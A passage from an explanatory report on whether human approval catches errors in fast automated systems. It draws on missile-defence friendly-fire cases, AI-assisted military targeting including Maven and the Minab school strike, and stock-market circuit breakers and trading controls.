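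Official investigators put more emphasis on stress and expectation. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US warship, the Stark, the previous year. The investigators thought the crew had unconsciously fitted the evidence to the attack they expected. *Machine Failing* cites later work that gives more weight to information overload and awkward displays. Both explanations could be true, since people doing sums in their heads under fire may fall back on what they already believe.

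This was almost the opposite of automation bias, because the crew held on to their own account when the machine's data contradicted it. An automatic rule that required a target to be descending might have done better, but one that required only an unidentified aircraft coming closer might have fired even sooner. The case shows that a person can introduce an error that the machine has not made, but it does not show that the machine would have decided correctly.

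### The Gettysburg fires at its own jets

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected when they saw the interceptor turn towards them, and rescuers picked them up.

The crew of a second F/A-18, about a minute behind, saw the explosion and then another missile coming toward them. It missed by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

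The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, describes a decision by the captain, not an automatic launch, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Gettysburg's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed intermittently, and the people on watch did not know it was malfunctioning at the time. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share positions, had also dropped out repeatedly. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

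The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier's group, but it had operated with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. It had rejoined three days earlier, and its crew took no part in planning the strike on Yemen that the group launched hours before the shootdown. Investigators said the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They concluded that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that action at several levels could have prevented it.

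The people best placed to correct the mistake could not do so in time. Calls to cease fire, including "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, went unheard or ignored. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the carrier group first realised something was seriously wrong when its lawyer noticed that the display now marked as friendly what it had earlier shown as a missile. Word of possible friendly fire spread over the following minutes, but nobody gave any orders.

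The captain lost his command in January 2025. The Navy's investigators held him responsible despite the faulty equipment, because they thought he could have understood and reduced its problems. But a senior officer said the IFF problem went beyond the cruiser, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

According to press reports, a Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot down three US F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026. If so, this would be another case in which a human decided to fire, but press reports alone are not enough to establish the cause.

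### How the Army and Navy divided authority

Patriot and Aegis can both be set to fire only when a human approves or to fire automatically unless a human stops them, but CSET found that the Army and Navy had developed different habits for using them.

| Function | Navy's Aegis | Army's Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying tracks automatically | Separate settings to query IFF, assign identities and remove false tracks | One automatic identification mode |
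| Computer selects threats, person fires | "Auto SM" | Semi-automatic mode |
| Computer fires unless a person stops it | "Auto-Special" | Automatic mode |
| Service's general preference | Human decisions | The system's decisions |

The Navy's separate settings let a crew automate part of the identification work and do the rest themselves. Hawley criticised Patriot's automatic mode for lacking such choices, since it gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors also help identify a track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode.

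Changing the staffing or settings does not remove the time limit. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF might malfunction and advised sending aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, it said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A sailor following that instruction with only a minute to decide would treat an aircraft that did not reply much as Patriot's computer treated the Tornado.

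CSET concludes that neither approach is fail-safe. The accidents cannot show which is safer without knowing how many friendly aircraft each system tracked and how often its crew nearly fired. The conditions also differed. Patriot crews in 2003 had to stop ballistic missiles while thousands of friendly flights passed through the area, whereas the Vincennes crew encountered an airliner during a gun battle at sea.

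### What human approval can prevent

| Shootdown | Who decided to fire | Main error | Would required approval have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | The crew | Believed a climbing airliner was descending | No, people chose to fire |
| Tornado, 2003 | The crew, in the British account | Computer labelled a jet as a missile | No, if the crew launched it |
| F/A-18, 2003 | The computer (Hawley) or the command centre (CENTCOM) | False track | Perhaps, with a separate launch order |
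| Gettysburg, 2024 | The captain | Took a returning jet for a missile | No, people chose to fire |

Approval can stop a wrong shot if the person giving it has evidence the computer lacks and time to use it. In most of these cases, such evidence existed elsewhere. Battalion headquarters had a wider view of the airspace than the battery that shot down the Tornado, and the Gettysburg received calls to stop firing. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was in the ship's own system. Working data links or a clearer display might have helped more than another approval step.

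Even when operators approve fire without thinking, the approval step can help by causing a delay, if the information on their screens is about to change. The Tornado might have survived if the operators had hesitated for a few more seconds, but the same delay against a real missile could be fatal.

These accidents are also a biased sample, because a list of shootdowns omits every time an operator recognised a friendly aircraft and refused to fire. Those refusals rarely make news. Human approval may therefore prevent more mistakes than the table suggests, although nobody can estimate how many from the accidents alone.

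A judgement of automatic fire should also count its successful interceptions. In 2003, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. Patriot units did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were likely to land, according to Boese in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic", so this record is good evidence that highly automated missile defence can work.

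Nine missiles is a small sample, however. Even if Patriot had failed against 28 per cent of such missiles, it would have had about a one-in-twenty chance of stopping all nine. The missiles were also fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight.

A perfect record against missiles is also poor evidence about the risk to friendly aircraft. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were fratricides. A system that fired at everything would stop every missile it could reach, but it would also shoot down friendly aircraft. CENTCOM (2026) announced in June that US forces had intercepted multiple Iranian ballistic missiles and drones, but the number of interceptions cannot settle the case for automatic fire unless we also know the firing mode and how many friendly aircraft were nearby.

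Hawley still supports automatic fire against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm operators who tried to approve each shot. He warns that operators can trust a machine too little as well as too much. The case for automatic fire is strongest where nearly everything in the sky is hostile, as it would have been for Safeguard.

A compromise that allows automatic fire at ballistic missiles but requires approval for anything that might be an aircraft can fail if the computer's label decides which rule applies, because a wrong label can remove the check. Patriot had labelled the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so under this compromise the system could have fired at it without approval.

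The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, better IFF and safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor would give a missile crew a reason to doubt a hostile label even when IFF fails, as long as flight planners and the people placing the batteries use the same map.

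## What does human approval achieve when AI speeds up target selection?

As with missile launches, human approval can stop a mistaken air strike only if the reviewer has independent evidence and time to use it. Reviewers have less time for each target as software proposes more of them, unless commanders add reviewers or limit the number of strikes.

A planned attack on a building does not have a missile crew's deadline, but commanders may have a thousand such attacks to approve.

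### From sensor data to an approved strike

The US military calls the sequence that leads to a strike the "kill chain". Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) and Defense One (2026) describe its stages, which in simplified form are:

1. Satellites, intercepted signals and other sources supply data.
2. Analysts work out what a site or vehicle is and record it in a target database.
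3. Planners pick targets that serve the aims of the operation and rank them.
4. Staff match each target with a weapon and plan the attack.
5. Lawyers and other specialists review the target, and a commander approves it.
6. Operations staff send orders to the units, and a crew launches the weapon.

AI now shortens steps 2 and 3 most. In the 2026 war with Iran, US planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said that before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven can rank targets by importance, then use damage reports after an attack to produce a new list within minutes.

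The commander still signs at step 5. Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions." But the software has already influenced which targets reach the commander, and the approval depends on facts that someone recorded at step 2, perhaps years earlier.

Those facts are worth checking because Maven can misidentify objects. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data reported in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Maven may have improved since then.

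### How long is there for each target?

The average time available to review a target is

minutes per target = (reviewers × hours each works × 60) ÷ number of targets

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, the Los Angeles Times reports. By then, the Pentagon had cut CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. One person reviewing 1,000 targets over those 24 hours without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each, compared with about 14 minutes if ten people had split the work.

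This calculation assumes that the team reviewed every target on the day of the attack, without sleep, but commanders left the team out of the planning. Lawyers, analysts and commanders also reviewed targets, but nobody outside knows how many people did this or how long they worked, so nobody outside can calculate the real average.

The pace fell after the first day but remained high. Democracy Now! (2026) cites the administration's count of 11,000 targets by the 32nd day, or about 350 a day. A single reviewer working 12 hours a day would have had about two minutes per target.

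Planners can spread the reviews over a longer period. If a proper check takes half an hour, 1,000 checks take 500 hours, which ten people working ten-hour days could finish in five days, and one person in 50. The US planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which is a reason to strike many targets at once. But checks on buildings need not wait until the last few days, because buildings do not move. Mobile missile launchers are different, because a check made five days earlier is a poor guide to where a launcher is now.

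### What the Air Force experiments measured

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in a series of short experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies and a military team built the tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons in combat. A follow-up called MASH linked tools for the tasks from the first three experiments.

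The Air Force published most of the results itself. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reported on DASH-1. Henley's later releases, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* and *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, covered DASH-3 and MASH. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the programme, gave the DASH-2 times in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

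| Experiment | Task | People alone | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible and allowed | Time not published | Decisions seven times as fast |
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | Choose a weapon for a known target | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Write a full plan of action | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans workable | Under a minute, 97% workable for the best tool |
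| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 50–60 minutes for one tasking | Five or six taskings in the same time |

The MASH figures come from one captain's account of his own team. The Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported on the experiment, and its programme director described only "initial trends".

In DASH-2, the software wrote plans about 400 times as fast as people did, but someone still had to check them. If an officer takes one minute to check each plan, ten machine-written plans are ready after just over 10 minutes, while people take 16 minutes to write three. The machine-written plans are then ready only 1.6 times as fast, or about 5 times as fast if the officer checks just three of them.

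The officer could safely ignore the other seven because they are alternatives for the same attack. Two developers in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). A commander would use perhaps one solution for each problem. Target lists are harder to review because every target listed may be struck.

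The evidence on errors is less clear. According to the official account of DASH-2, the software was about as accurate as people. Major General Claude said that some of its plans would not have worked and the mistakes were subtle. His example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* was a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a cloudy day. Both accounts can be true if people's plans had as many faults. But a person would catch the infrared mistake only by comparing the weapon's sensor with the weather, which takes expertise and more than a glance.

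The conditions of DASH-3 favoured the software, which seemed to plan better than people did. Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that he had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could use them. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

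Linking tools, as in MASH, can also compound their errors. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time, and a mistake by any of them spoils the plan, about 73 per cent of plans will be sound (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). This assumes that the mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them between steps.

Practice may explain some of the gains in speed. In DASH-1, battle managers first worked without the software and then faced similar scenarios with it. The captain in MASH was comparing his team's work with the tool to the team's work a week earlier.

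The Air Force Research Laboratory's human performance wing collected data on DASH-2 operators, including their workload, but the Air Force's releases on DASH and MASH do not report how many wrong proposals operators approved. DASH-2 also took each target's identity as given, so it did not test whether anyone would notice if a supposed military base was something else.

### The strike on the school in Minab

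On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

UN investigators said in September that there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. They found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". As quoted by the Los Angeles Times, the finding is about verification, not AI.

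By late September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility or released its own investigation. Egypt Independent reports that CENTCOM received the findings in April and that an official blamed the delay on failures that went back years and needed more study. In March, CENTCOM declined to comment on whether AI had a role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials. They told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and that it had a football pitch and brightly painted walls in 2018. An analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main target database. The site was entered into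 Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day.

The officials also blamed compressed planning and too much reliance on AI. Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a different account from CNN's sources, who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about outdated intelligence, but that people ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if they concern different staff or different software, but they suggest different remedies. Adding alerts might help if staff relied on ones that did not exist, but if staff ignored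 the alerts they had, more could make things worse, as with the 711 warnings that the Citigroup trader dismissed.

None of this establishes that AI chose to attack a school, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) makes the same point about the available reporting. People created the wrong label, failed to correct it, and approved the strike. AI may have contributed by moving the target through the process faster, or by giving staff false confidence that someone or something had checked it.

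Defense One goes further and says the strike indicates that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September made a similar argument, warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

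The target's history makes the argument about speed less convincing. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years after US intelligence warned that it should be removed. If the letter is right, slower procedures had failed repeatedly before anyone was in a hurry. Rushing removed the last chance to catch the mistake, but more time would have helped only if someone had used it to look beyond the database. A reviewer might have had doubts within minutes of opening a recent satellite image, but would probably have approved the strike after an hour of rereading the database entry.

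A review by the civilian-harm team would have included mapping the civilian areas around the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and the officials said no one on the team had looked at Minab. They could not say whether a review would have raised questions about the site.

### Reported review times in Gaza

The best-known claim about rushed approval is that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike during the war in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported this in +972 Magazine in April 2024, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that software called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the main check was whether the target was a man.

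The Israeli military disputed this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed targets, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. But the officers' account concerned what people did in practice, and the military's description of its rules does not establish how long the reviews took. Neither side has published review records that outsiders could check.

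If the officers are right, what the check covered was as much of a problem as how short it was. Confirming that a target is male can reveal that the software has marked a woman by mistake, but not that a man is a civilian.

Estimates of Lavender's error rate are also uncertain. Abraham's sources put it at about 10 per cent, and *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) gives 10 to 20 per cent. Mackiewicz's figure needs caution, because his list of failures in automated or AI-assisted targeting includes the 2015 Kunduz hospital strike, which he attributes to wrong coordinates.

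### Does faster analysis leave more time for judgement?

Supporters of AI targeting tools say that faster analysis gives people more time to think. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that, after a later DASH experiment, an Air Force Research Laboratory scientist said well-designed teaming can free up an operator's "cognitive resources". *The Machine Staff*, published in War on the Rocks, argues for using AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while largely preserving the part that coordinates it and answers for it.

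Critics expect human approval to become a formality as AI produces more targets. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their current form of oversight while selecting targets at machine speed. It proposes redesigning oversight and agreeing in advance which judgements people must make.

Either side can be right, depending on how many targets commanders ask for. Suppose one officer prepares and reviews targets for eight hours a day, and AI cuts preparation time from 50 minutes per target to 5.

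| Targets per day | Preparation for each | Time left to review each |
|---|---|---|
| 8, without AI | 50 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 8, with AI | 5 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 32, with AI | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 80, with AI | 5 minutes | 1 minute |

In this invented example, the officer can handle four times as many targets without shortening the reviews. Beyond that, each extra target leaves less time to review the others. The officer may also miss details when AI takes over the preparation, because someone who spends 50 minutes assembling the evidence on a site may notice a playground while doing so.

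The limited evidence suggests that commanders use much of the saved time to take on more work. The captain in MASH described completing five or six taskings in the time one used to take, rather than doing one more carefully. In Iran, planners cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in a day. But neither case has records of how long reviews took, and commanders might have assigned more reviewers.

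AI could also help check targets. Since the Minab strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. They have caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. Software might be able to recheck thousands of database entries against new satellite images every week, which a small staff could not do. Someone would still need the time to investigate what it flagged and the authority to remove a target.

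### Which records would settle the dispute?

The number of wrong strikes depends on the quality of both the proposals and the reviews:

wrong strikes = proposals × share that are wrong × share of wrong proposals that reviewers miss

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 20 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the mistakes let 4 through, while those who catch 20 per cent let 16 through. Armed forces would need to know their reviewers' catch rate to judge whether approval works.

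The rejection rate alone does not show whether reviewers are catching mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are mistakes. Reviewers who reject 20 proposals may have caught every mistake, but if they chose the 20 at random, they probably caught none. A low rejection rate can result from good software or careless reviewers.

Review times are more useful if the log also records what each reviewer looked at. A two-minute review that included a new satellite image may be a better check than a ten-minute review of the original entry alone. Average review times can also mislead, because a few long reviews can hide hundreds that lasted seconds.

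The catch rate is hard to measure in war because unnoticed mistakes go unrecorded, but exercises can measure it directly. The Air Force could plant a school labelled as a barracks among the targets in a future DASH experiment, then count how many teams approve the strike with and without the software.

Wartime logs would also have to show which proposals came from software, and they probably do not always do so. In 2024, CENTCOM's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify targets for strikes in the Middle East, according to Airwars, and the Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had caused one civilian casualty. But when pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq that year, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used (Hehir 2026, *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*). Without that information, nobody can tell how often reviewers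 reject the software's proposals or how many of its mistakes they catch.

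## Which safeguards slow or stop fast trading, and do they work?

Market halts are the only safeguard in fast trading that reliably gives people minutes to think. Limits inside a trading firm, deliberate delays and batch auctions all act too quickly for anyone to intervene, so people have to use their judgement when they write the rules.

### Halting the whole market

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts or restricts trading when prices move too far too quickly. US exchanges created theirs after October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 22.6 per cent in a day. The current rule compares the S&P 500 with its previous close.

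| Fall in the S&P 500 | Time of day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Before 3:25 p.m. | 15-minute halt, once a day at most |
| 13% | Before 3:25 p.m. | 15-minute halt, once a day at most |
| 20% | Any time | Trading ends for the day |

A computer checks the index every second and automatically halts trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds if the index falls far enough. People then have 15 minutes to read the news, inspect their programs and change their orders. The programs can keep running during a halt, however. During the halt of 18 March 2020, the exchange operator Cboe told its members that most of its exchanges would go on accepting new orders and cancellations.

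The market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Exchanges and industry advisers concluded in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes after each halt ended, and quotes soon became steadier.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because quotes would probably have steadied later that morning even without the halts. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, and the first 15 minutes of trading are usually the most volatile of the day. The exchanges were also judging their own rule, with advice from some of the largest trading firms.

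*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a stronger method, comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period. It found that the halts made prices more volatile and widened spreads immediately after trading resumed, but also increased trading volume, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most. Buyers were scarce in the 2010 flash crash, so a halt that brings them back may be worth a few minutes of wider spreads.

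In March 2020, CME, where the E-mini futures trade, did not receive the automatic halt messages, so its staff still had to listen to a conference call between the exchanges and stop the futures by hand. They did so about a minute after each trigger, and around 4,400 contracts traded during those delays. The delays did little damage, but the steepest part of the 2010 crash lasted only four and a half minutes.

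### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Critics of circuit breakers worry that traders who see a halt coming will sell early to avoid getting stuck, and so cause the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. A trader who may need to sell that day has reason to hurry if

chance of a halt × cost of being stuck > cost of selling now

Suppose that selling immediately into a falling market costs a trader 1 per cent of the shares' value, being unable to sell until tomorrow costs 4 per cent, and being unable to sell for 15 minutes costs 0.2 per cent. The trader should sell early if the chance of an all-day closure is above 25 per cent, but should never sell early to avoid a 15-minute halt, even a certain one. Each early sale pushes the price closer to the level that triggers a closure, which gives the next trader more reason to sell.

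China's circuit breaker was likely to make investors rush to sell before trading stopped. A 5 per cent fall in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. After the first halt, a further fall of about two percentage points would prevent investors from selling until the next trading day.

China's stock market hit both circuit-breaker triggers on 4 January 2016, the breaker's first day. It hit both again on 7 January, within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule the next day. An SEC advisory subcommittee later cited some evidence that selling in China had intensified near the 7 per cent trigger, and recommended raising the first US trigger from 7 to 10 per cent.

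Two days of trading are too few to show how much of the selling the breaker caused. *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, published in The Trade on the first of those days, attributes the sell-off to weak manufacturing data. Investors selling because of the economy would also have sold faster as prices fell.

The United States had a similar experience on 27 October 1997, when a fall of about 4.5 per cent in the Dow triggered a 30-minute halt. The index dropped another 200 points in the 24 minutes after trading resumed, and a second trigger closed the market for the day. According to the MWCB Working Group, the industry came to think that the triggers were too low and that setting them so close together might have added to the selling. Exchanges then raised the first trigger to 10 per cent. That was too high to halt the 2010 flash crash, in which the Dow fell about 9 per cent,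 and the exchanges later lowered it to 7 per cent.

The Working Group found no magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent in March 2020. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell 6.07 per cent without reaching the 7 per cent trigger. After each of the four halts, its low was between 8 and 12.2 per cent below the previous close, short of the 13 per cent trigger.

The 11 March figure is relevant but covers only one day. The lows after the halts are weak evidence of whether traders had rushed to sell before them. On 16 March the index crossed the trigger one second after the opening, so traders had almost no time to rush during normal hours. The best test is 18 March, when prices drifted down for about two hours before the halt at 12:56 p.m.

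Other researchers studied trading as prices neared the trigger and reached different conclusions. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought the price falls appeared to accelerate near the trigger, which fits a magnet effect but also fits ordinary panic. WFE, the stock exchanges' trade association, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts. WFE's members have an interest in the answer, but its test is more direct because it measures what traders did.

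The magnet effect therefore seems to be a serious risk when a second trigger is close to the first and would end trading for the day, but a small risk when a trigger only halts trading for 15 minutes. The 20 per cent trigger is untested because the S&P 500 has not reached it since the exchanges adopted it in 2012.

### Price bands for single shares

The market-wide breaker does nothing for a single share that collapses while the index holds steady. After the flash crash, US exchanges introduced the Limit Up–Limit Down plan, which blocks trades too far from a share's recent price. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out how it works:

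1. Computers average the share's trade prices over the previous five minutes to get a reference price.
2. For large companies' shares above $3, no trade may take place more than 5 per cent above or below that price. For most other shares above $3, the limit is 10 per cent. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and some bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.
3. If the best offer to sell falls to the lower band, or the best bid to buy rises to the upper one, a 15-second countdown begins.
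4. If nobody has traded with that quote or cancelled it after 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

A large company's share with a reference price of $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. This price band works at machine speed, blocking a trade at $23.70 without anyone having to notice a problem first. A person then has 15 seconds to find out what is wrong, or a little over five minutes if trading in the share pauses.

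About 11 per cent of the 97,195 countdowns in 2025 led to a pause. The rest ended within 15 seconds, perhaps often because programs had cancelled the quote or traded with it. There were 10,763 pauses, or about 43 a day, up more than a fifth from 2024. Shares priced at $3 or more outside the large-company group made up 41 per cent of all securities but accounted for roughly 65 per cent of the pauses.

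The bands respond to sudden moves but can miss slow ones, because the reference price follows the market. If a large company's share falls steadily by 1 per cent a minute, its average price over the previous five minutes is only about 2.5 per cent above the current price, so the share never reaches a 5 per cent band. After half an hour, it has lost 26 per cent of its value without a pause in trading.

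Very short crashes can also stay within the price bands. In the earlier sweep-order example, a $50 share fell to $49.50 within milliseconds, which was still far above the lower band of $47.50. Price bands limit the size of such jumps but don't prevent them.

### When the safeguards got in each other's way

On 24 August 2015, US share prices fell sharply at the opening after a global sell-off. This was the first severe test of the reforms made after the flash crash, and several safeguards interfered with each other.

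The New York Stock Exchange uses some human judgement to open its shares on volatile days. On one such day, this took time, and trading went ahead in the rest of the market. According to a study by SEC staff, part of which appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the exchange had opened only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35 a.m. and 86 per cent by 9:45.

The published S&P 500 generally used prices from each share's main exchange. Until a share listed in New York opened there, the index used that share's closing price from the previous Friday. The index therefore fell only 5.2 per cent, while SPY, the large fund that tracks it, fell 7.8 per cent. SEC staff calculated that the shares inside the fund had fallen 8 per cent at their actual trading prices. An index built on current prices would have fallen more than 7 per cent and halted the market.

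It is unclear whether a halt would have helped. SPY had recovered past its opening price by 9:40, so a halt at 9:35 would have interrupted the rebound. But more than a fifth of S&P 500 stocks fell at least 10 per cent below their previous close in the first 15 minutes of trading, and people who sold at those prices might have benefited from a halt.

Price bands caused a different problem. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading pauses that morning, 1,058 of them in just 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares. Market makers value such a fund from the shares it holds. Many of those shares had not yet started trading in New York, so market makers had less information, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

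Late openings cannot be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares was also very volatile even though all Nasdaq shares had opened on time.

The pauses also slowed the recovery. NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists many of these funds, limited how far a fund's price could move in the auction that ended a pause. The Trade reports that this left many orders unfilled. The limit was meant to prevent absurd prices, but it kept some funds near those they had already reached.

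Exchanges later improved the auctions. By March 2020, NYSE Arca and one Cboe exchange could extend an auction when the price needed to move further. The MWCB Working Group reported that, in the half hour after the market-wide halts, funds on these exchanges were less likely to pause again than funds on Nasdaq, which did not yet have this feature. This is the result the change should have produced, though the funds on each exchange may have differed in other ways.

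### Limits inside the trading firm

A market halt is a poor defence against a single firm's runaway program, because the firm can lose a fortune, as Knight did in 45 minutes, while the overall market barely moves. Regulators therefore require firms to control their own orders.

The US market access rule requires brokers with direct connections to exchanges to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose price or size suggests a mistake. RTS 6, the EU's standard for algorithmic trading, also requires live monitoring, limits on the number of messages a firm sends, and a kill switch that immediately cancels the firm's open orders and blocks new ones. Britain kept this standard after leaving the EU.

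A pre-trade check is a consent rule applied by a machine, so no order leaves the firm until the machine has approved it. An employee watching a screen has only a veto, and can use it only after some orders have gone out.

Under RTS 6, a monitoring alert must appear within five seconds of the event that causes it. Knight built up unwanted positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second. If an alert takes five seconds, and an employee needs another minute to understand it and press the kill switch, a program running at Knight's rate will have built up about $160 million of positions. An automatic block at the $2 million limit on Knight's account would have stopped the program in under a second.

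A trading limit only stops orders that exceed the specific quantity it checks. Most of Knight's orders were unremarkable individually, so a cap on order size would have let them through, but a cap on the total position would have stopped them. People also have to set limits at sensible levels. Citigroup's hard limits blocked more than half of its $444 billion mistake, but about $189 billion of orders still reached the trading algorithm.

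The kill switch leaves the decision to a person, who may have to make it before knowing what is wrong. Stopping at once is better if

chance of a fault × loss per minute × minutes needed to find out > cost of a needless stop

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the program is faulty, a faulty program loses $10 million a minute and a needless stop costs $4 million. The employee should then stop the program if finding the cause would take more than two minutes. A firm can do this calculation in advance and authorise its technicians to act on the result, which Knight had not done.

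Stopping has its own risks. A firm that cancels all its orders may be left holding shares whose risk it can no longer offset. If many market makers stop together, as some did in 2010, there may be nobody left to buy.

### What British supervisors found

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Many ran these controls on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm.

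The weaknesses were mostly in how people managed the controls. At some firms, it was unclear who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how they worked. Those staff are supposed to challenge traders' choices, but they can't argue that a limit is too high if they don't know what it does. Some firms also kept lists of their algorithms without recording who was allowed to operate them.

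Testing also varied widely. The best firms tested their algorithms against past periods of market stress and added new periods as they occurred, while others seemed to consider only a narrow range of market conditions. Firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulations, and some lacked a good technical understanding of how those algorithms had been developed.

The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required formal assurances of progress from two of the ten firms. Its review relied heavily on the firms' own assessments and supporting documents, along with data requests and meetings. The review is good evidence that the controls exist, but it does not show how they would perform against a program behaving in a way nobody expected.

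### A delay of 350 microseconds

Another approach is to change the market so that traders profit less from speed. IEX, a US stock exchange, sends incoming orders through a long coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds.
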